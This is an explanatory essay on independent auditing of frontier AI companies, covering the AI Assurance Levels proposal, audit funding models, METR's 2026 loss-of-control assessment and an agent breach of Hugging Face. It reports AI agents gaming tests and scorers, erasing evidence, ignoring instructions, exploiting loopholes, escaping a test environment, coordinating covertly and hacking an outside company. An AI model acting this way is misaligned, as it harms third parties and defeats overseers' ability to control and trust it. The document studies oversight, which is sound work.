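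Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, wrote the paper with 47 co-authors. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that Brundage had founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to push for such audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, it had raised $7.5 million by its launch, partly from employees of leading AI companies and partly from the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard for AI. Two of that firm's staff are among the co-authors, as are staff of METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions. These organisations could all get more work if audits became normal, which is relevant to the paper's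 discussion of insurance and the demand for testing.

Auditors would judge a company against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour such as deleting important files, theft or sabotage of models and data, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. The proposal compares this list with 300 recent entries in the AI Incident Database and finds that it misses only incidents that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. The proposal leaves out slow social changes, such as people losing skills they no longer practise, and most questions about open-weight models, which anyone can download.

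### Why audit the whole company

An auditor who assesses one model correctly can still reach wrong conclusions about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways auditors can make it.

Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible system and missing a riskier one. A company may sell a chatbot that refuses to write malware, while its engineers use a version that never refuses and can edit the company's code. An auditor who tests only the chatbot gets an accurate result for it but does not assess the riskier internal version.

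Configuration drift makes a finding outdated when the company changes something around the model. Suppose an auditor finds in March that an assistant cannot leak customers' data because it has no way to send anything outside the company. If the company lets it send email in May, the finding no longer holds, even though the model is the same.

A system can also be unsafe when each of its parts seems safe. A model may refuse to plan a fraud, but a criminal can ask for a realistic invoice in one conversation and a mass-mailing script in another, and both answers look harmless. At DEF CON in 2024, the organisers connected OLMo to its filter incorrectly, so some requests got through even though the filter had correctly classified them as harmful. Judging the parts separately can also overstate the risk, since a model with alarming abilities may be fairly safe behind strong controls.

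Lastly, a company that protects its product well may still protect its secrets badly. Its public interface may check passwords, limit requests and watch for abuse, while the model's weights sit on a research server that hundreds of people can reach. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards that the auditor tested. According to the paper, thieves have already taken AI research from at least two frontier companies.

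In the April 2026 podcast *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the same shift from auditing models to auditing organisations. In practice, this means auditors study systems, hardware and governance together. For example, computing power that nobody can account for may point to an undisclosed model. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and under what pressure, helps an auditor judge how far to trust it.

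The four errors are good reasons to look beyond the model, but an auditor who tries to cover everything in little time may learn little about any of it. The proposal allows a single audit to be narrow, provided the report relates its findings to the company as a whole and other audits cover the rest.

### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rate the audit rather than the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

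| | AAL-1, limited | AAL-2, moderate | AAL-3, high | AAL-4, very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Several versions of the model through an API, with chain of thought, output probabilities and removable filters; a few internal documents | Gray-box access; safety documentation; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use, decisions and incidents | White-box access to all models; training data; any process, decision or relevant employee | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; physical sites at short notice |
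| Methods | Auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; limited red-teaming; document review; interviews with key staff | Repeating a sample of the company's tests; extensive red-teaming; matching the tested model to the one in use; interviews across departments | Constant automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen; study of models' internals | Several independent teams; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers |
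| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; practice that departs from policy in the areas examined | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot rule out | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring or hardware | Entirely new evasion methods; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
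| Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | Possible already | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 with significant investment | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 with significant investment |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. METR read an unredacted version of a related safety document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

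The paper calls the model access at AAL-1 "black-box", but that access includes the chain of thought and output probabilities, which the paper elsewhere treats as gray-box. A company that gave an auditor only the access its paying customers get might therefore claim an AAL-1 audit without providing the access AAL-1 requires.

At the two highest levels, the main difficulty is completeness, or showing that the company has left nothing out. For example, an employee can carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick. To look for hidden training runs, auditors would compare the computing power a company owns with the work in its logs. If the logs account for 92% of the available computing time, the auditor has to find out whether the other 8% was idle or was used to train an undisclosed model. This comparison doesn't help if someone has falsified the logs, so AAL-4 adds records that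 nobody can alter without detection.

Companies have good reasons to keep much of this information secret. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could help, but they are still too slow to use at scale. Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried a different method of mutually confidential testing, but only on small systems not in commercial use. The date of late 2027 for AAL-4 therefore seems very optimistic, and according to the proposal itself, this level appears infeasible today. A simpler option is to station auditors inside the company with the same access as an ordinary employee, as American regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants.

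### Grading an invented audit

If an auditor spends six weeks at an AI company, queries its model through an API, interviews ten employees and reads documents the company selected, the audit is AAL-1 at best. Six weeks fits that level, and so does the API access if it covers several versions of the model and lets the auditor switch off the filters.

The interviews are the most thorough part of the audit. If the ten people come from safety, security, policy and product teams, and the auditor asks how they made particular decisions, this part resembles AAL-2. But the paper gives months of work and gray-box access as minimum conditions for AAL-2, and interviews cannot make up for a lack of either, however good or numerous they are.

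Letting the company select the documents is a serious problem because it can leave out evidence of violations. Suppose the company made 60 release decisions last year and broke its own safety procedure in nine of them. If it hands over the records of 12 decisions that followed the procedure, the auditor has no chance of finding a violation in those records. If the auditor instead drew 12 of the 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one violation would be about 89%. The auditor would get far better evidence from the same amount of reading, with almost no extra burden on the company.

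An AAL-2 audit would take perhaps four months and require gray-box access and a full list of records to sample from. The auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model it examined is the one customers use. AAL-3 would require a commitment of several years and the right to examine anything.

The grade also limits what the auditor can responsibly write. After the six-week audit, it could report that it found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. After the longer audit, it could add that the company had followed its release procedure for this model. Neither audit would support a claim that the company has no dangerous system elsewhere.

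### Independence, expiry and publication

Under the proposal, an auditor's fee could not depend on the result. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit, and other team members would have to disclose theirs. People who move between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction, would face a waiting period. Because experts are scarce, a recent employee could still do a narrow technical job on an audit that someone else leads. The proposal would also limit the sale of consulting to audit clients and standardize contracts so that companies cannot shop around for the easiest terms.

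The limit on how much of an auditor's fees can come from one client will be hard to follow. Financial auditors typically treat a client as a threat to their independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of their annual fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier AI companies would need at least seven equally large clients to keep each below 15%, and there may not be enough such companies. The proposal acknowledges this problem and suggests a higher limit, or auditors that also do other work.

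Under the proposal, the auditor would choose its own methods and could widen the inquiry if it found something unexpected. The company could correct factual errors in the draft and add its objections to the record. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about the missing information, as financial auditors may. Companies would normally still choose their auditor, which the proposal warns has caused recurring problems in other industries. The proposal explicitly calls for independently selected teams only at AAL-4.

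Findings would expire when the facts behind them change. Each would name the model version, safeguards and form of release it covers. In the earlier example of the assistant that gained access to email in May, the finding about data leaks would lapse until someone reviewed it, but a finding about the company's board could stand. Under the proposal, auditors would check slow-moving matters, such as safety culture, once or twice a year. Releases and serious incidents would prompt separate reviews, and software would monitor the model's behaviour constantly. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to cancel a finding. Companies and auditors would probably argue about this often, since models change every few weeks.

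The final report would set out the audit's scope, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning, and recommend repairs. It would also list anything the auditor could not examine and explain why. The board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full text. The public would get a summary, which the auditor would confirm is fair. An arbitrator or the supervising body would settle disputes over redactions. This would be a large improvement on the OpenAI contracts that let the company approve whatever its assessors publish.

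Companies may repair problems before the auditor publishes. That is good for safety, but a June summary could make a company that had twenty serious faults in March look the same as one that had none. Publishing the number of serious faults and how long each took to repair would show readers more about the company's habits, and would rarely help an attacker.

The proposal does not require companies to make the recommended repairs. Pressure to make them would have to come from customers, insurers, investors or a regulator. Governments could also refuse to buy AI for hospitals or the military from companies without a suitable audit.

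### Who should pay

AI companies and philanthropists currently fund most of this work. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors' independence by who controls them. The lowest grade is for self-review, and the highest is for auditors who are appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company and have an enforceable right of access. Most outside audits of algorithms fall in between, because a separate organisation does the audit but the audited company pays for it.

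Under this arrangement, auditors may be too lenient. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting. Andersen sometimes had to judge work it had helped to design, and it rewarded its staff for keeping clients happy. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 reduced the conflict between auditing and consulting, but companies still pay their auditors. A flat fee for an AI audit would not remove the bias either, because an auditor may hope for next year's contract or early access to the next model.

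Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund instead. Their model is TÜV, the German inspection system. After a steam boiler explosion killed one person at a brewery in 1865, more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. That association became the first TÜV, and TÜV inspections now cover products ranging from cars to medical devices.

Under the 2025 plan, each leading company would pay a fund about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. That spending was then $19 billion to $100 billion per company, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and would move them to another company after a set period.

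Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. By these estimates, even the smallest of these contributions would pay for several AAL-2 audits, so money is not the main obstacle for the largest companies. Control of the fund is the weak point. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund and provide the first money. No single company could easily buy a lenient report, but the contributors might all prefer easy tests. As long as payment is voluntary, an unhappy company could also threaten to leave.

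Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so Brundage and colleagues see them as natural employers of auditors. But they have little reason to pay for research into harms that rarely lead to claims, such as emotional dependence, or into a catastrophe too large for any policy to cover. Some insurers already exclude AI from their policies. Koivula and Tlaie add that a failure in a widely used model, unlike a car accident, could affect the whole world at once, and that insurance would work only with clear laws on who is liable. Insurers seem better suited to paying for audits of ordinary business use than of the most extreme risks.

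A regulator could collect fees and hire the auditors itself. This would remove commercial pressure but could invite political pressure, for example to be lenient with a national champion or to investigate a company the government dislikes. CAISI has lost directors and left reports unpublished, which shows that a public body can be fragile too. Donors can pay for work that no client wants, but their support is unpredictable, and auditors may concentrate on the risks that interest their donors. Some donors may also have ties to the industry, as AVERI's do.

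There is little evidence on which model works best. Brundage and colleagues cite one of the few tests, a field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat that Esther Duflo and three other economists published in 2013. The researchers assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck their work. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully than those the factories hired as usual, and the factories they inspected then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things together, it doesn't show how much the payment alone mattered. But it does support having someone other than the company choose and pay the auditor.

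Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular model and ask for progress by the end of 2026. But they require outside payment for AAL-3, which they think might be possible early in 2027. A common fund that appoints the auditors looks like the best starting point, as long as a law or binding contract makes companies contribute to it and give the auditors access.

### The auditor of auditors

After Enron, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an American nonprofit that sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and punishes misconduct. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. Being private would let it pay more than the civil service and adapt faster, while the government would have the final say on its standards.

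The new body would accredit auditors and could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. It might check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and comparing the two auditors' conclusions. It could also run a public website showing each company's policies, lead auditor and latest findings. Many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments might appoint and remove them, so that no single country controlled it.

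Accreditation would have tiers. Applicants would first show basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then qualify in a speciality such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could do limited technical work under a lead auditor.

The accounting precedent is only partly encouraging. The American board's inspections have repeatedly found auditors who missed details or completed checklists without noticing larger problems, and these failures continue.

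A supervisor can rely too much on the companies it supervises, as the Federal Aviation Administration did with Boeing. By the time two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the agency had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, 39% reported undue pressure from management. If the supervisor of AI companies has no experts of its own, it could likewise end up approving audits it doesn't understand.

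Creating such a body would probably require legislation. Until then, the authors want companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund public reports, issued at least every three months, on the number of auditors and the quality of their work. The reports could embarrass a careless auditor but not stop it from doing audits.

### Objections and replies

Auditors need criteria to judge companies against, and *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* points out that no standards exist for auditing AI safety and security. Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors can start with companies' own policies, existing laws and informal best practice, and develop standards as they learn. This is enough to catch a company that breaks its own promises, but it works less well when a company promises little. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that companies' claims are often vague and that laws generally require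 only some kind of safety policy. Auditors could fall back on best practice, but until they agree on what that is, a company could look for an auditor with low expectations. The EU's Code of Practice would help with some risks, although its signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

The shortage of auditors is just as serious. The proposal estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside evaluation of frontier AI, many of them in government institutes. It puts METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. It suggests that accountants, security testers and academics could join these specialists and soon provide enough people for the lower levels. Academics, however, may want a job at the company they are auditing. Markets for outside testing can grow very large. In product safety, manufacturers put the mark of Underwriters Laboratories, the American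 testing organisation, on 22 billion products a year. But that organisation developed its standards over many decades, while the proposal hopes for AAL-3 within about a year.

Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to rely heavily on automation. An AI auditor could help with the workload, but *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* warns that it may miss the same faults as the system it examines if both use the same underlying model. If the company's system misses a fault with probability p, the AI auditor misses it with probability q, and their misses have correlation r, then the chance that both miss it is pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)). If each misses 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, both miss 1% of faults. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%. Using a different developer's model would probably lower the correlation, though models with similar training data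 may still fail on the same cases.

Audits may also reassure people more than they should. Financial auditors call this the expectations gap. The public thinks a clean audit means there is no fraud, but the auditor promises only reasonable confidence that the accounts are right. Under the proposal, every report would state the assurance level, assumptions and exclusions. This would help careful readers, but a company could still advertise its product as "independently audited" without mentioning those details.

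Calling AAL-1 an audit at all makes this confusion more likely. The proposal concedes that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards, and an AAL-1 auditor can easily make most of the four errors it warns about. Accountants call their lighter examinations "reviews". Using that word for AAL-1, and keeping "audit" for AAL-2 and above, would mislead fewer people with no downside.

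Small firms might find audits too expensive. Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups could decide not to launch a product, and suggest that expert regulators quickly grant exemptions where the risk is low. They also limit their proposal to developers whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. But their definition of a developer includes companies that significantly extend someone else's model, for example by training it further or giving it new tools. A start-up with thirty employees could therefore count as a developer without having trained a model from scratch, and might have to pay $300,000 or more for an audit, with further reviews after major changes.

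European product rules offer one way to limit the burden. Manufacturers can declare many products safe themselves, but they must keep detailed technical records and accept legal responsibility, and high-risk products need an outside examiner. A start-up that adds a harmless feature to a model that has already passed an audit could make a similar declaration. The common fund would help start-ups that do need an audit. At 0.05% of capital spending, a firm that invested $20 million would pay $10,000, and the largest companies would cover most of the remaining cost.

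## METR's joint assessment of four AI companies

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine an AI company as a whole. The nonprofit evaluator METR tried part of this in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models and how the companies used them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May, assesses whether AI agents working inside the companies could escape human control.

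METR itself had proposed the plan in its *Progress Report* (2025), published the previous autumn. It would periodically assess each company for the risk of losing control of its AI and combine the results into public, industry-wide reports. METR told donors it could use about $5 million for this work in 2026.

### From questionnaire to publication

METR first negotiated an agreement with each company, with help from the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026). The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also answered a questionnaire about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was improving. METR also ran its own tests.

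METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR combined the information it was allowed to disclose with public evidence in a single analysis of more than 300 pages. A week before the planned publication date, it sent the companies a draft for their information, not approval. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

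The assessment was probably closest to an AAL-1 audit on the scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed. METR saw internal models and private incident records, which is more than AAL-1 requires, but the assessment window was only a month. Much of the evidence about internal use also came from the companies' own answers, so METR had some of the same problem as an auditor who reads only the documents a company selects.

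### Why METR assesses companies at intervals

Most outside testing, including much of METR's own earlier work, happens shortly before a model's public release. METR compares this with crash-testing a car, where the main danger is to the customer. But an AI agent can do harm before release, because the developer may already be using it to write code or run experiments.

Assessing a whole company at set times reduces what Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. For example, suppose a company finishes a model in January, puts thousands of copies to work on its own systems, and releases it in June. An outside test in late May comes after almost five months of internal use. If the company never releases the model, nobody outside tests it.

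The findings go out of date between assessments. METR published its report nine weeks after the assessment window closed and warned in it that the danger would grow substantially within months. An extra assessment after any large jump in a model's abilities would help, though the companies would have to tell METR about the jump.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR organised its evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards). It applied all three to what it calls a rogue deployment, a set of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

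To judge the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents recreated some programs that would take a person weeks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents did best on tasks where progress was easy to check, such as finding software vulnerabilities. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent, which are the skills an agent would need to stay hidden.

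METR assessed motive mostly by looking at what agents had done. It gathered incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests. It rated each incident on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it did to avoid detection. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* describes an OpenAI agent that ignored an instruction to use certain software and inserted code to erase the evidence. An Anthropic agent exploited a loophole in its assignment although the programmer had told it not to cheat.

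METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no case in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. The evidence for motive is therefore weaker than the word suggests. For example, an agent might start unapproved copies of itself to finish a job sooner, without wanting to escape. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, which seems right because a model may treat them as fiction.

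As for opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that it varied in quality and could fail.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

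This is a judgement about what the agents could have done. The reassuring half assumes that the company is already investigating or trying hard to stop the deployment. METR considered it plausible that agents could start a small deployment that nobody was looking for. The conclusion also covers only four companies in early 2026, and does not extend to newer models or to developers that did not take part. By August, METR's *Featured Research* listed an investigation of how OpenAI's agents had hacked the company Hugging Face, an incident that took place after the assessment.

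### What the companies could remove or refuse

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, some of which required it to submit reports for approval, but also says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". The companies kept several other ways to influence what the public learned.

Each company could remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR could tell readers about a removal, but did so only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that this judgement was subjective and that it did not disclose the removal of some interesting supporting details. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't tell how much each company removed.

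A company could also leave silently any time before it approved the use of its information. Since METR wrote the private reports before asking for that approval, a company could apparently read METR's assessment of it and then withdraw. If the company with the worst results did so, the published findings would make the industry look better than it was, and outsiders would not know why.

METR's home page lists Amazon, along with the four participants, as a company with which it has piloted frontier risk assessments, but Amazon is not in the report. The page doesn't specify which exercise Amazon joined, so its absence is not evidence that it withdrew. Readers can't rule that out, however, because the rules let companies withdraw silently.

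METR also acknowledges informal pressure, because it needs good relations with the companies. One reader commented under METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". This need affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. METR rarely contested redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. That is a reasonable standard, but an evaluator that didn't depend on the companies might have judged some of those claims relevant.

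The companies did not pay METR. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR describes this free use as significant and relies on it for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a company that withdrew it after a dispute could disrupt more than an assessment. METR's listed funders include the UK's AISI and foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, a stricter policy than that of Brundage's institute, AVERI, which has accepted them.

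Taking part was voluntary, and METR's account of the terms mentions no duty for the companies to act on what it found.

### A single-model evaluation a month later

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under older-style terms. The post opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve it. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without its guardrails, the raw chain of thought, and updated answers to parts of the pilot's questionnaire.

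METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human expert when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate therefore depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

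| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. It therefore did not believe the model had reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

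In a footnote, METR explains that it and OpenAI informally understood that OpenAI's review was meant to protect confidential information, not to approve conclusions about risk. METR changed no conclusions because of the review, and it thinks a developer can reasonably check that a report doesn't reveal trade secrets. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

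That legal right matters most when the findings are bad. If OpenAI's private scores had shown that the model had reached the Critical level, METR might have needed OpenAI's permission to report that. Under the pilot's terms, OpenAI could have removed the scores or left the exercise early, but it could not have vetoed the final report.

METR was also somewhat reassured by the model's open misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it. This reasoning arguably makes both good and bad behaviour ambiguous. METR says that distinguishing good behaviour from hidden misbehaviour takes deep access to a company's internal systems, which a traditional test before release doesn't provide. That is a good argument for assessing the company, though the pilot's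 questionnaire provided only some of that access.

METR's terms did not steadily improve over the year. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Two weeks later, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under better terms.

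| METR's work in 2026 | What a company could stop or remove | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint report on four companies, May | Non-public information about itself, or its own participation before it approved disclosures | Only removals it judged highly relevant |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June | Conclusions that depended on non-public information | That OpenAI had to approve the post, and that no conclusions changed |
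| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | Any part, or the whole review | That Anthropic removed nothing |
| Review of Anthropic's automated R&D section, November | Any non-public information | All removals important to its conclusions |

### What pooling four companies gains and loses

If an evaluator studies only one company and that company withdraws, there may be nothing left to publish. In the pilot, METR could have continued with the other three companies if one had withdrawn. This reduced each company's power, although METR still tried to keep all four satisfied.

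Pooling also gives better evidence about causes. If agents at only one company cheat on hard tasks, that company's training methods may be at fault, but if agents at several companies do it, the cause is more likely to be something they have in common. A company may also agree to disclose an embarrassing incident if its name isn't attached.

METR learned more from comparing the companies than the public did, because it deliberately avoided inviting comparisons of their abilities or safety. Suppose three companies require a person to approve every new group of agents, and the fourth doesn't. METR could truthfully write in a pooled report that practices vary. Customers and regulators would have no reason to prefer the three careful companies, and the fourth would have little reason to change. METR might tell the fourth company privately, but outsiders couldn't check whether the company had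 acted.

Some findings can still be traced to individual companies, including the two incidents that Futurism describes. A review of one company can be much more specific. In November METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. That threshold is a specific standard to which Anthropic can be held, and "the industry" as a whole has no equivalent.

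A review that names the company can still leave out much of the detail. The November review was part of a larger assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their research too.

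METR could keep most of the advantages of pooling and lose less information by adding a page on each company to the joint report. Each page would give the number of redactions, the questions the company declined to answer and the main weaknesses METR found. METR could also name every company that started the process, including any that left. Companies might refuse to join on those terms, which is presumably why METR's first attempt let them leave without being named.

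Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* recommends the pilot as a template for what Congress should require, citing its access to internal models and the companies' lack of approval rights. Those features are worth copying, but the option for companies to leave silently is not. A law could remove that option without the risk that every company stays away.

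## The Hugging Face breach: outside investigation and notice to victims

METR's joint report warned in May 2026 that AI agents inside a company could start acting together without anyone's permission. In July, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI then invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behavior. The breach, and others that became known later, raised the question of how quickly an AI company should tell the people whose systems its agents have entered.

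### From the attack to the reports

Most of the dates come from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

- **27 June.** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research environment. Staff traced it to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **5 July.** After a second alert, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They took the service offline and closed the weaknesses they knew of. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.
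- **11–13 July.** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.
- **17 July.** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data.
- **19 July.** Another alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its internal infrastructure.
- **20 July.** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.
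- **21 July.** OpenAI publicly admitted that its models were responsible.

In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had stopped the attack and made it public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

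According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion. The company reported it to law enforcement and promised to contact any affected partners or customers directly. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker and blocked the analysis, so the staff had to use an open-weight model on their own computers. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access to its models.

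### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the outside investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, joined them as a METR contractor. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but invited the researchers back for two more.

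The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the researchers had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196, found with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board, bringing the total to about 1,300. To test whether the collection was complete, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their collection covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity there. This largely solves the problem of an auditor seeing only what the company selects, though the researchers still had to ask OpenAI for data and could not search its systems themselves.

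They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but could not query the internal model that powered about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had cut off access to the model after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either. So nobody outside OpenAI could, for example, repeat the test with clearer instructions to see whether the agents still misbehaved.

Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 transcripts a day. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the attackers. The agents made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an attacker's message to Hugging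 Face without making clear that it was deceptive. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt's complaint that their output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

The researchers noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident they would have detected any. It would have been useful to have a second developer's model reread a sample of the transcripts as a check, though OpenAI might have objected to sending confidential records to a competitor.

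METR, as usual, took no payment, but the researchers used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

### What the investigators found

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a message board that one agent had set up, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them soon joined it.

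The investigation also changed the explanation for the attack. In July OpenAI had said that the agents broke in to get solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the way the instructions demand. Agents with impossible tasks worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they got them.

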